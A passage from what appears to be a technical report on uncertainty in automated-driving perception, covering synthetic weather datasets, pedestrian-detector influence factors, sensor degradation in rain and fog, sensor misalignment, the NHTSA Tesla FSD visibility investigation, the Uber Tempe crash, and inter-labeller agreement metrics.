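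Phan (2019) notes in *Bayesian Deep Learning and Uncertainty in Computer Vision* that recorded data are also limited because nobody can record the same scene twice under different conditions. A parked car, for example, may have left by the time it rains. Existing bad-weather datasets did not solve the problem either, because Raincouver had only 326 finely annotated images and the 5,683 in Berkeley Deep Drive had inconsistent labels.

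### One street under many conditions

Phan's research group at the University of Waterloo used computer graphics to make a virtual copy of a real urban area, in which software can change one property and leave every vehicle in place (Khan, Phan and colleagues, 2019, *ProcSy*). Khan (2019) gives the details in *Towards Synthetic Dataset Generation for Semantic Segmentation Networks*. The model covers 3 square kilometres of Waterloo, Ontario, and the dataset contains 11,000 views from its roads: 8,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Rain, cloud and puddles each have five levels from 0 to 100 per cent, and the sun has 12 positions, so each view has 1,500 possible versions. The software also produces exact labels and distances, and maps of which parts of each vehicle are hidden.

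Khan tested DeepLab v3+, a segmentation network that assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. Khan scored it by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how well the predicted and labelled pixels of each class overlap, averaged over the classes.

In the first experiment, one network learned from 8,000 clean images. A second learned from 8,000 images divided equally between rain, cloud and puddles, at all five levels of each, so only about 1,600 of them were clean. The first network's score fell as any of the three factors increased, but cloud and puddles lowered it more than rain did. The effect of cloud surprised Khan, since clouds don't hide anything on the road. It occurred mainly because the network mistook cloudy sky for other classes, such as cars. Such mistakes lower the score for cars even if the network finds every real car. For example,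 if it labels all 10,000 car pixels correctly but also labels 5,000 sky pixels as car, the intersection over union for cars is 0.67. Puddles lowered the scores for people, cars and road because they reflect objects.

The second network's score stayed roughly level under all three factors and was only slightly lower on clean images. Most of the damage from clouds therefore came from their absence in the training images rather than from lost information. A scene property can raise the observed error rate through either cause, and retraining helps to tell them apart because it can't recover information missing from the image, such as the appearance of a hidden pedestrian.

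Khan then measured how many rainy images a network needs. With 3,000 clean training images and no rainy ones, mIoU in the heaviest rain was 61.8 per cent. Adding 100 images from the rain series raised it to 71.8 per cent, and another 900 added only 2 points. Khan attributes the plateau to raindrops that cover parts of the scene, causing errors that more data cannot remove. However, the added images showed streets already in the clean set, so Khan did not measure how much rainy images of new streets would help.

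Khan also tested how distance and occlusion affected the network trained on clean images. He divided the vehicle pixels in 270 images, containing 1,200 vehicles, into five bands of distance and five of occlusion, then calculated the accuracy for each combination. Without rain, accuracy was high over a wide range but generally fell as distance and occlusion increased. For nearer vehicles with less than 20 per cent occlusion, accuracy stayed stable up to a rain level of 50 per cent. In heavier rain, an area of lower accuracy appeared around 40 per cent occlusion at fairly short range.

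Khan describes the 270 images as coming from the training dataset, but Phan calls them a test set. If the network was trained on them, these results overstate its accuracy. Khan also found an unnatural concentration of vehicles at about 80 per cent occlusion and middle distance, because the software had failed to remove some that were completely or almost completely hidden. The results for heavy occlusion are therefore less reliable than those for vehicles in plain view.

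### Estimated uncertainty and the amount of training data

Phan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Synthetic Data*, used the same virtual streets to study estimated uncertainty. They added Monte Carlo dropout to DeepLab v3+ and made 50 passes over each image, which let them split the entropy of each pixel's class scores into aleatoric and epistemic parts. They trained one version of the network on 3,000 clean images and another on 8,000 images that included those 3,000. They again tested on 270 images and 1,200 vehicles, grouped into bands of distance and occlusion.

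Most of the results were as expected. Estimated uncertainty rose where greater distance or occlusion lowered accuracy, as it should if a vehicle is to treat it as a warning of possible errors. In a separate weather test, clouds changed the estimates much more than rain or puddles did, and they also had a larger effect on accuracy.

Estimated aleatoric uncertainty unexpectedly fell when the network had more training data. By definition, it should not have, because the additional images did not reveal the hidden parts of the test vehicles. Czarnecki extends the comparison to four training sets, with 500, 3,000, 8,000 and 13,100 images.

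A likely explanation is the formula for the aleatoric part, which averages the entropy of the class scores from each pass, regardless of why the scores are uncertain. Suppose a partly hidden car gets a probability of 0.7 in every pass because the network has had few similar examples. All the passes agree, so the epistemic part is zero and the aleatoric part is 0.88 bits. If more training raises the probability to 0.95 in every pass, the aleatoric part falls to 0.29 bits, though the image is the same. The 0.59 bits that disappeared were due to missing knowledge, but the aleatoric part had included them, even though it is meant to measure ambiguity in the data.

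Overconfidence could also have contributed. The network with more data trained for longer, 180,000 steps instead of 75,000, and long training tends to push scores towards 1. But with 16 image sections per step, it used each image about 360 times, compared with about 400 for the network with less data. Comparing the calibration of the two networks would help to show whether the lower estimates were justified.

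More data may still help when the aleatoric estimate for distant or half-hidden vehicles is high. Developers can check by training on sets of increasing size and seeing where the estimate levels off.

### Which factors limit pedestrian detectors

The Waterloo experiments vary a few factors in one network, whereas Bayzidi and colleagues compared 21 possible factors in six pedestrian detectors. Faster R-CNN, FCOS, RetinaNet and SSD300 output only boxes, while Mask R-CNN also outputs an outline and Keypoint R-CNN also outputs body points. All six networks were trained on more than 200,000 synthetic samples from the German project KI Absicherung, and all except Keypoint R-CNN were then trained further on CityPersons, which has 3,500 real samples drawn from Cityscapes. The evaluation covers only pedestrians within 50 metres, because the synthetic data contain so many distant ones that they would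 have obscured the effects of the other factors.

For factors that describe a single pedestrian, Bayzidi and colleagues measured recall, the share of labelled pedestrians that the network finds. They could not use precision, because a false alarm has no true distance or occlusion. They called a factor limiting if recall changes strongly with it and the change does not simply follow how often each level of the factor occurs in the data. The second condition is meant to exclude factors that cause errors only because the training data contain too few examples.

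Nine of the 21 factors qualified as limiting, and occlusion had the strongest effect. In a thesis, co-author Smajić examined the same factors, also using six networks, a synthetic dataset and a smaller real one, but counted 16 as limiting.

| Result | Factors |
|---|---|
| Limiting in both studies | Occlusion, distance, box height, crowdedness, edge strength in the whole image, edge strength at the pedestrian's outline, edge strength in the background, fog, road wetness |
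| Limiting only in Smajić's thesis | Entropy of the pixels in the box, brightness in the box, box aspect ratio, number of visible pixels, cut-off at the image border, sky type, time of day |
| Limiting in neither | Brightness of the image, contrast, difference in contrast between pedestrian and background, lens flare, darkened image corners |

The two studies also disagree about entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are. Smajić names it among the four factors with the most severe effects, whereas Bayzidi and colleagues rejected it. This may be because Smajić introduced a metric that separates pedestrians relevant to safety from the rest. Judgement also played a part, because both studies assessed the factors by inspecting graphs. Bayzidi and colleagues, for example, accepted edge strength at the outline despite its low correlation coefficient. They advise against dismissing the factors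 they rejected until someone repeats the test with more balanced training data.

The nine factors on which both studies agree are more credible, but some of them are linked, so they are not nine separate causes. Box height and distance largely measure the same thing, because the pinhole formula gives box height as a constant times real height divided by distance. Crowding and occlusion are also linked, because people in a crowd tend to hide one another. Statistical studies of recorded nuScenes data try to separate such factors.

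The agreement on edge strength suggests that a visible outline matters more than a bright image, but this result applies only to daylight. The synthetic images have three categories for time of day, "day", "low sun position" and "medium sun position", and none for night. ProcSy has no night scenes either, because the sun is its only light source, and Khan's experiments did not test the sun's position. None of these studies shows how a detector performs on the woman at the kerb at night under street lamps.

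The choice of network can also change the effect of distance. SSD300 takes images of only 300 × 300 pixels. Resizing a Cityscapes image of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels to fit would shrink the pedestrian at 50 metres in the earlier table from 68 × 20 pixels to about 20 × 3. With a required overlap of 0.5, SSD300 had an average precision of 0.44 on CityPersons, compared with 0.80 to 0.83 for the other four networks. The lower resolution probably explains part of this gap, but SSD300 is also a much smaller network.

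### From rendered streets to real ones

With rendered images, testers can attribute a change in errors to the one factor they changed, but the size of the change may differ on real images. A DeepLab v3+ network that Khan trained only on ProcSy reached an mIoU of 11.0 per cent on Cityscapes, compared with 71.7 per cent for one trained on Cityscapes. Further training on about 300 real images raised the ProcSy-trained network's score to 36.3 per cent. When Khan replaced the simple vehicle models in ProcSy with ones that had about ten times as many polygons, the score for cars on real images fell from 35.7 to 6.4 per cent.

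These figures show that a network trained on ProcSy is unsuitable for real streets, but not whether distance or occlusion affects a network differently in rendered images than in real ones, which matters more for a study of influence factors. A more direct check is to train a network on real images and see whether it behaves the same way on synthetic scenes. Wrenninge and Unger (2018), in *Synscapes*, made this comparison with their own synthetic dataset and consider it a key test of whether a simulation is equivalent to reality.

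Bayzidi and colleagues calculated correlations with recall for both synthetic and real images. The coefficients for occlusion, entropy and contrast were similar in both, but those for edge strength, brightness in the box and the difference in contrast between pedestrian and background were not. Real images therefore support the finding on occlusion, but the coefficients for light and edges need to be measured separately on real images. The similar coefficients are not fully independent evidence, because the networks tested on real images started from weights learned on synthetic ones.

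Segmentation accuracy also can't be applied directly to detectors, because it counts pixels rather than objects. An accuracy of 80 per cent for the pixels of half-hidden vehicles could mean that the network labels 80 per cent of every vehicle correctly, or that it misses one vehicle in five completely, which is far more dangerous. Pixel accuracy also gives the most weight to objects that cover the most pixels, so in the earlier table a pedestrian at 10 metres counts as much as 25 at 50 metres. A completely hidden vehicle has no visible pixels, so missing it does not lower the accuracy.

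The measured effects are also specific to the generation of networks tested. DeepLab v3+ dates from 2018, and FCOS, the newest of the six pedestrian detectors, from 2019. A newer detector may need fewer pixels to recognise a pedestrian, which would change its sensitivity to distance, but a pedestrian 50 metres from the same camera would still be 68 pixels tall in the image.

Khan proposes annotating real recordings with and without each factor, then checking whether networks trained on those recordings react as they did in simulation. Khan also recommends testing factors in combination, because the experiments tested rain, cloud and puddles separately and these usually occur together on real roads.

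## Sensors and weather

Light from a pedestrian passes through air, glass and a lens before a camera records it. Fog weakens the light, raindrops bend it and dirt on the glass blocks it, so the image can lack details that would otherwise be visible. Lidar and radar transmit their own signals, which cross the same air twice, to the object and back.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records brightness and colour in every direction within its field of view. It has finer angular resolution than lidar or radar, but it does not measure distance directly. Each pixel has a maximum value, and where glare from a low sun pushes pixels to that maximum, a pedestrian disappears into uniform white. Sunlight scattered inside the lens also lowers contrast in the rest of the image.

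Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. A return after 333 nanoseconds comes from 50 metres away, and a timing error of 1 nanosecond shifts the result by 15 centimetres. The strength of the return depends on how much light the surface reflects, and it falls with the square of the distance. A lidar that can just detect a pale coat reflecting 40 per cent of the light at 100 metres could detect a dark coat reflecting 10 per cent only up to 50 metres.

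Radar uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long, and measures how fast an object is moving towards or away from the car by the change in their frequency. It is poor at separating objects that lie in nearly the same direction. The smallest angle it can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, so a 10-centimetre antenna resolves about 2.2 degrees, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. At that distance, a woman at the kerb and the parked car beside her may give a single echo.

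Wavelength also determines how weather affects a sensor. Fog droplets are much larger than a wavelength of light but far smaller than a radar wavelength, so fog scatters light and barely affects radar. Raindrops are large enough to return a radar echo.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Streaks, lower contrast, reflections from wet ground | False returns from nearby drops, mirror images from wet ground | Slightly weaker echoes, more clutter near the car |
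| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Weaker returns, plus false returns from the fog | Little effect |
| Snow | Flakes hide parts of the scene, and snow covers lane markings | False returns from flakes | Little effect in dry snow, but wet snow on the cover weakens the signal |
| Low sun | Saturated pixels and stray light | More background noise | Little effect |
| Dirt or water on the sensor | Blurred or hidden areas | Weak or missing returns | Strong loss under a film of water |

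A second sensor helps most when it fails under different conditions from the first. For example, adding lidar to a camera helps little in thick fog because fog degrades both, whereas adding radar helps more.

### How fog and rain weaken light

Each metre of uniform fog removes the same fraction of the light that enters it. The share that gets through a distance d is

t = exp(−βd)

where β measures how dense the fog is. Fog also scatters daylight into the camera. If J is the brightness of an object in clear air and A the brightness of the fog, the camera records

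I = J · t + A · (1 − t)

As distance grows, every object approaches the colour of the fog. Meteorologists define visibility V as roughly the distance at which 5 per cent of the light or contrast remains, which makes the attenuation coefficient β about 3/V. For a visibility of 100 metres, β is 0.03 per metre. The table assumes that the same value applies to the lidar's laser light.

| Distance | Contrast left for a camera | Lidar return left |
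|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 55% |
| 20 m | 55% | 30% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.2% |

The lidar values are the squares of the camera values because the pulse crosses the fog twice. This loss is in addition to the normal loss with distance. In the earlier example of a coat 5 per cent darker than the wall behind it, the difference shrinks to about 1.1 per cent at 50 metres if the fog is as bright as the wall. That is close to the random fluctuation of a pixel that counts 10,000 photons.

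Rain weakens light much less than fog does. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020) calculates the fraction of light that gets through as exp(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d), where R is the rainfall rate in millimetres per hour and d is the distance. The formula gives plausible results if d is in kilometres. In extremely heavy rain of 100 mm/h, 71 per cent of the light from an object 50 metres away still gets through, the same as in fog with a visibility of about 440 metres. If a detector does badly in ordinary rain, the cause is therefore more likely to be streaks, wet surfaces, darkness or drops on the lens than haze.

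### An indoor rainstorm

Engineers can measure the effects of weather on sensors by creating it physically, adding it to recordings by computer, or recording it on the road. A physical test lets them repeat one scene with and without rain. Hasirlioglu and Riener (2019), in *Challenges in Object Detection Under Rainy Weather Conditions*, did this with a rain simulator that covers a length of 50 metres at CARISSMA, a vehicle safety test centre in Ingolstadt, Germany. They placed a standard dummy car 10 metres from a camera, a lidar and a radar, and recorded it first in dry conditions and then in rain of 100 mm/h, a rate they chose to make the effects clearly visible.

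The camera software still found the car in the rain, but the classification score fell from 0.89 to 0.70. The box drawn around the car moved 13 pixels to the left and grew by 6 per cent. The total strength of the brightness edges on the car fell by 49 per cent, which probably explains both changes, because the algorithm that drew the box searched for patterns of edges. With the car at 30 metres, the software produced only false detections even in dry conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how much rain shortens the camera's range.

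The lidar lost only 4 per cent of its points on the car, but extra points were a larger problem. Some pulses bounced off the wet floor and created a mirror image below the ground, which the software merged with the car into one object about twice the car's real size. Reflections from drops also produced two false objects between the lidar and the car. Removing weak returns would delete the reflections from drops, but Hasirlioglu and Riener warn that it would also delete some real points.

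The radar echo from the car fell by 1.23 decibels, losing about a quarter of its power. Radar software reports an object when the echo rises above a threshold, which it calculates from the signal at neighbouring distances. Water drops close to the sensor reflected enough energy to distort this calculation. Three of the four threshold methods reported objects that did not exist, though all four still detected the car.

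Counting only missed objects would have shown no effect of rain on any of the three sensors. However, these were single comparisons with simple algorithms, and Hasirlioglu and Riener trained the camera's box detector on just 233 pictures of vehicles. They also kept the sensors outside the rain because some were not waterproof, so no drops collected on a lens or on the radar's cover. Earlier research they review found that a film of water on the cover strongly weakens the radar signal, so the small loss measured in the hall probably understates the loss on a wet car.

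### Rain added to recordings

Computer-generated weather lets researchers test many more scenes and set exact severity levels. Tremblay and colleagues estimated the distance of every pixel in real driving images, used those distances to add the haze that distant drops cause, and drew individual rain streaks using a physical simulation of falling drops. They raised the rainfall rate in steps from 0 to 200 mm/h while keeping the streets, traffic and labels the same.

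The effect of rain depended strongly on the task. On 7,481 images from KITTI, six object detectors lost at least 12 per cent of their clear-weather score in rain of 200 mm/h, and three of them lost 25 to 30 per cent. Faster R-CNN and DSOD were the most robust. Six segmentation networks on Cityscapes did worse, with losses of almost 60 per cent in strong rain. One of them, ESPNet, lost 85 per cent of its score at 200 mm/h and fell from the top three in clear weather to last place. A network's rank in clear weather is therefore a poor guide to its rank in rain. On nuScenes, the error of two networks that estimate distance from a single image rose roughly in proportion to the rainfall rate, to about three times its clear-weather value.

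The simulation adds rain streaks but no puddles, reflections or dark clouds, and it restores each image's average brightness afterward. To supply the missing features, Tremblay and colleagues trained a second network to turn clear images into rainy ones. It made roads look convincingly wet, but it blurred whole images and added reflections of objects that weren't there, and the researchers couldn't control the amount of rain. In a survey of 67 people, real photographs of rain scored 0.77 for realism on a scale from 0 to 1. Images from the second network scored 0.68, images with physically simulated streaks scored 0.44, and images combining the two methods scored 0.52. People judge realism by different features than a detector uses, so these ratings don't show which images give the most accurate error rates.

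A simpler method is to corrupt the data without modelling the weather, for example by blurring images or deleting lidar points at several levels of severity. This makes it easy to compare detectors under identical conditions, but a given level of blur does not correspond to a measured amount of rain. Testing a detector that combines camera and lidar is harder, because the corruption has to be consistent across both. If software adds rain to the images but leaves the lidar points clean, the detector can rely on better lidar data than it would get in real rain.

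### Rain and fog on real roads

Recordings made in bad weather capture all of the weather's effects on the signal, including drops on the lens. Tremblay and colleagues used such recordings from the nuScenes driving dataset to measure how rain affects object detection, keeping only images whose weather label agreed with a historical weather database. They trained YOLOv2, a fast object detector, on clear images alone, then tested it on 1,000 clear and 609 rainy ones. Mean average precision was about half as high on the rainy images, but the paper is inconsistent about the exact figures. It fell from 32.5 to 16.3 per cent according to the text, and from 24.7 to 11.1 per cent according to the table.

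Detection performance fell more in the real rain of nuScenes than it did for any of six detectors under the heaviest simulated rain on KITTI. No falling rain is visible in the nuScenes images, but they are dark and have blurred drops on the lens. For distance estimation, simulated rain did more harm, tripling the error, while real rain raised it by 19 per cent. The results are not directly comparable, because the datasets differ, as do most of the detection networks. But they suggest that simulated streaks and the rain in nuScenes test different problems, and that a loss measured with one should not be used to predict the loss with the other.

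Real recordings also leave many factors uncontrolled. The rainy test images come from only 15 scenes, and those streets may have been harder for reasons unrelated to rain. Nobody measured the rainfall, so the results cannot show how errors rise as rain gets heavier. Some of the loss may also come from training without rainy images, since Khan's experiments with synthetic streets showed that including a few can remove much of an apparent weather effect.

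Researchers studying fog have relied heavily on Foggy Cityscapes, a version of Cityscapes with fog simulated using the two formulas above. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) reports that further training on such images raised average precision for cars from 30.5 to 35.3 per cent on real foggy images. This suggests that the simulated fog resembles real fog to some extent, but the test had only 33 finely annotated images. The simulated fog is also uniform and always in daylight, while real fog drifts in banks and, at night, scatters light from the headlights back at the camera.

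Taylor and colleagues measured how weather affects a detector at the confidence threshold it would use on the road. They took YOLOv8x, trained on everyday photographs, and looked for thresholds that would keep the share of missed objects below 20 per cent. On DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 25.1 per cent of objects in fog when it used a single threshold for all conditions. On BDD100K, a larger driving dataset, it missed between 28 and 36 per cent of objects at night when it used a threshold chosen on clear days.

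Setting a separate threshold for each condition brought the misses back under 20 per cent but let through more false detections. There were between 1.6 and 6.2 per image in DAWN and between 43 and 117 at night. The night-time detections would be unusable on the road without further filtering. The car must also identify the weather to apply the right threshold, and the methods Taylor and colleagues tried for recognising weather from camera images did not isolate fog.

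### Dirt and distorted windscreens

A camera can also lose information when the air is clear. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* classifies 30 causes of degraded camera data and models two independent ones, obstruction and windscreen distortion. An obstruction such as dirt hides part of the view. A curved or uneven windscreen bends light, which moves and deforms objects in the image.

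The study applied dirt and distortion to the images given to neural networks, first separately and then together. The combined loss in performance was not simply the sum of the separate losses, possibly because both factors affect the same pedestrians. If dirt and distortion each make a detector miss the same 5 pedestrians in 100, together they cause 5 misses instead of 10. They can also cause more than 10 if the detector can find a pedestrian who is partly hidden by dirt or distorted, but not one who is both. A test on clean but distorted images can't distinguish these cases.

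### Misaligned sensors

To combine data from several sensors, the software needs to know where each one is and which way it points. A knock, a repair or a loose bracket can make these values wrong. If a sensor's yaw, its rotation to the left or right, is off by an angle θ, an object at distance d appears to move sideways by

s = d · tan θ

An error of 0.5 degrees shifts an object at 50 metres by 0.44 metres. The same error shifts the object by about 17 pixels at any distance in the image of the hypothetical camera used earlier, which has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. The table shows the effect on the lidar box of a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide when the software projects it onto the camera image. The last column is the intersection over union of the misplaced box and the correct one.

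| Distance | Sideways shift | Width in image (pixels) | Overlap of the two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.09 m | 100 | 0.70 |
| 20 m | 0.17 m | 50 | 0.48 |
| 50 m | 0.44 m | 20 | 0.07 |
| 100 m | 0.87 m | 10 | 0 |

At 10 metres, the software would still combine lidar points with the right pixels. At 50 metres, only about one in eight of the pedestrian's lidar points would land on her in the image, and the rest on the background. Under the lenient nuScenes matching rule, the misplaced box would still count as correct, but a score that accounts for location error would show the mistake.

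Testers can use recorded data to measure how sensor misalignment affects a detector. They change the stated yaw of one sensor in small steps, for example from −1 to +1 degree, and run the same detector each time. Plotting miss rate, position error and reported confidence against the angle shows whether accuracy falls gradually or drops sharply at some angle, and whether confidence falls with it. To estimate how much misalignment contributes to uncertainty in real cars, testers also need to know how far the sensors drift in use. At 50 metres, each degree of yaw error shifts an object's measured position sideways by about 0.87 metres, so if a fleet's typical yaw error were 0.1 degrees, the typical shift would be about 9 centimetres.

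An error in pitch, the up-and-down tilt, can be far worse because some systems estimate distance from where an object meets the road. For a camera 1.3 metres above a flat road, the feet of a pedestrian 50 metres away are only about 1.5 degrees below the horizon. A pitch error of 0.5 degrees changes the estimated distance to 37 or 75 metres, depending on its direction. Braking tilts the whole car forward, so this kind of error can occur even when the camera is mounted correctly.

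Clock offsets between sensors also cause position errors. A car at 50 km/h moves 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds, so if two sensors' clocks differ by 50 milliseconds, their measured positions for a stationary object differ by more than the yaw error in the example.

A constant misalignment may do less harm if it was also present in the training data, because the network can learn to compensate for it. Tests that introduce misalignment only after training measure the effect of a change in alignment, as happens when a sensor shifts in use.

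### Where to put the sensors

A higher camera can see more of what is behind an obstacle. In the earlier example of a child behind a parked car, 6 centimetres of the child are visible to a camera at a height of 1.3 metres, and 16 centimetres are visible to one at 1.8 metres. The child is completely hidden from a camera in the front grille at 0.6 metres.

The car's roof and bonnet can hide the nearby ground from a sensor mounted high up. A camera on the roof also lacks the wipers that clean the windscreen for a camera mounted behind it. Sensors mounted low collect more spray and dirt.

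Comparing sensor placements on real roads requires recording the same traffic from each one. Simulation makes this easier because software can render the same scene from any position. For a fair comparison, testers should train a separate detector for each placement. Otherwise, a detector may do badly with a new placement only because it wasn't trained on data from that height.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

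The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating how Tesla's camera-only Full Self-Driving (FSD) system responds to poor visibility in use. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but requires the driver to supervise it. Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It also added software to detect when poor visibility has degraded the cameras' performance.

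NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes, and closed it on 18 March 2026. The closing record, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), counts nine crashes, one fatal. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

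The suspected defect involves how the software estimates its uncertainty as well as how it detects objects. Any camera will miss objects in strong enough glare, but NHTSA is concerned that the software also failed to detect that the camera's view was poor, so drivers didn't know they had to take over.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation software in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The update might have affected three of the nine crashes, according to Tesla's own analysis. Tesla said in April 2025 that a method it calls "direct photon counting" eliminates the degradation from glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars.

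NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall, on the day it closed the evaluation. In the opening record, NHTSA estimates that the investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles and lists six more incidents to examine. It also warns that gaps in Tesla's data and labels may have caused under-reporting of crashes.

NHTSA then sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) on 2 July, asking for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The agency also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres during each second of delay. Another question concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Full answers from Tesla would provide some of the measurements missing from the public record.

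Nine crashes alone are not enough to measure how much the risk of a crash rises in glare or dust, because that also requires knowing how far the cars drove in those conditions. In its question about mileage, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly figures by vehicle model and driving mode, but not by visibility.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, the radar document and the individual crashes, but not for those on detection distances and warning times. The investigation still appears to be open, since Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a separate crash on 13 October, describes it as ongoing.

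## Unclear object definitions and imperfect labels

People who label recorded sensor data can disagree about what it shows. For example, in an image of a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, one labeller might mark a pedestrian and another a cyclist. They may have read the definition of "pedestrian" differently, the image may have been so dark that both had to guess whether she was riding, or one of them may have clicked on the wrong class.

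### Definitions, ambiguous scenes and mistakes

Under Czarnecki and Salay's definition, a woman who is in the road with a bicycle but not riding it is a pedestrian. A labeller who has only a list of class names could reasonably label her a cyclist. Even the written definition doesn't settle whether her box should include the bicycle, or which class she belongs to when she puts one foot on a pedal and rolls. These questions arise even in sharp images taken in full daylight. Ambiguity in the scene is a separate problem, and two careful labellers who share a definition can still disagree about a dark shape 80 metres away. A mistake is a label that the labeller would correct on a second look.

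| Source | Effect in training | Effect in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Definition open to several readings | The network learns a mixture of readings, or one wrong reading with high confidence | A detector that follows another reading counts as wrong, and one that shares a wrong reading counts as right |
| Ambiguous scene | The network learns the labellers' guesses and habits, such as leaving out doubtful shapes | Correct detections can count as errors, mostly for distant, hidden or dark objects |
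| Mistake | Random mistakes weaken learning, and repeated ones become a pattern | Correct detections count as errors in any kind of scene |

If 60 per cent of the people pushing bicycles in the training data are labelled "cyclist", the network minimises its loss by giving each of them a cyclist score of 0.6. A clearer definition would remove this uncertainty, even though it looks like noise in the data. If all the labellers call these people cyclists, the score approaches 1 and agrees with the labels in a test set from the same labellers.

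### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with a driving system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was developing. The system sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the system classified her. The first entry in the table comes from radar and the rest from lidar.

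| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
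| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away and tracked her until the impact, but the NTSB found that it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each class came with an assumption about movement. The software generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her as if she were standing still.

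Even a correct classification might not have been enough. The system assigned no destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could use their speed to predict a crossing if it continuously classified them as pedestrians. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

Czarnecki and Salay's concept of a pedestrian includes motion and activity as well as the class name, so omitting people who cross away from crosswalks is a flaw in the concept. Lack of experience is a less likely explanation, because Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and their operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met such people.

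NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection could have stopped in time. The system took 4.4 seconds to recognise the emergency, then suppressed braking for another second. Uber had added this delay to avoid needless hard braking after false alarms. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, was streaming a television show on her phone, and Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. The crash had too many causes to show how much the definitions alone raised the risk. The timeline also doesn't explain why the class kept changing, which could result from inconsistent labels, too few training examples of people with bicycles, or sparse lidar returns.

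After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber then ran a newer version on the sensor data from the crash. Uber told the NTSB that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The newer version also included other changes, so the improvement isn't due to the new definitions alone.

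### Measuring disagreement between labellers

Developers can measure disagreement by having two or more people label the same images separately. The simplest score is the share of objects on which they agree, but it is misleading when one class is rare. Suppose two labellers each mark 10 per cent of 1,000 objects as pedestrians, and their labels agree for 95 per cent of the objects. If they had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "pedestrian" for 1 per cent of the objects and something else for 81 per cent, so they would have agreed on 82 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

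κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.72

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The labellers in the example disagree about 50 objects, so each has marked 25 pedestrians that the other has not. Those 25 are a quarter of the pedestrians each labeller marked.

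Kappa also depends on how common the class is. If two labellers each mark 2 per cent of the objects as pedestrians and agree on 98 per cent of all objects, kappa is only 0.49, and half of the pedestrians each labeller marked are in dispute. Comparing kappa between datasets is therefore safest when each class is about equally common in both.

Kappa needs a list of objects that both labellers have judged, but in object detection the labellers also decide which objects to mark. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024), in *Label Convergence*, use a version of Krippendorff's alpha that first matches boxes by their overlap. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works for any number of labellers. They sort the disagreements into five types: badly drawn edges, wrong classes, missed objects, extra objects, and groups that one labeller marks as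 separate objects and another marks as one. Wrong classes and missed objects were the most common types in the datasets they examined.

The natural measure of uncertainty in a labelled box's position is the spread of each edge across labellers. If each labeller's placement of an edge varies around the true position with a standard deviation of 0.15 metres, and their errors are independent, the difference between two labellers has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √2, or 0.21 metres. Testers can therefore estimate one labeller's spread by dividing the standard deviation of the observed differences by √2.

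These scores don't show why labellers disagree, but developers can investigate by giving a labeller the same image again some weeks later. Most mistakes should disappear the second time. Disagreement about near, clearly visible objects suggests an unclear definition, while disagreement that increases with distance or darkness suggests ambiguous scenes. Repeated labelling cannot reveal an error that every labeller makes, such as calling the woman with the bicycle a cyclist, because their labels still agree.

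### Label noise in the measured error

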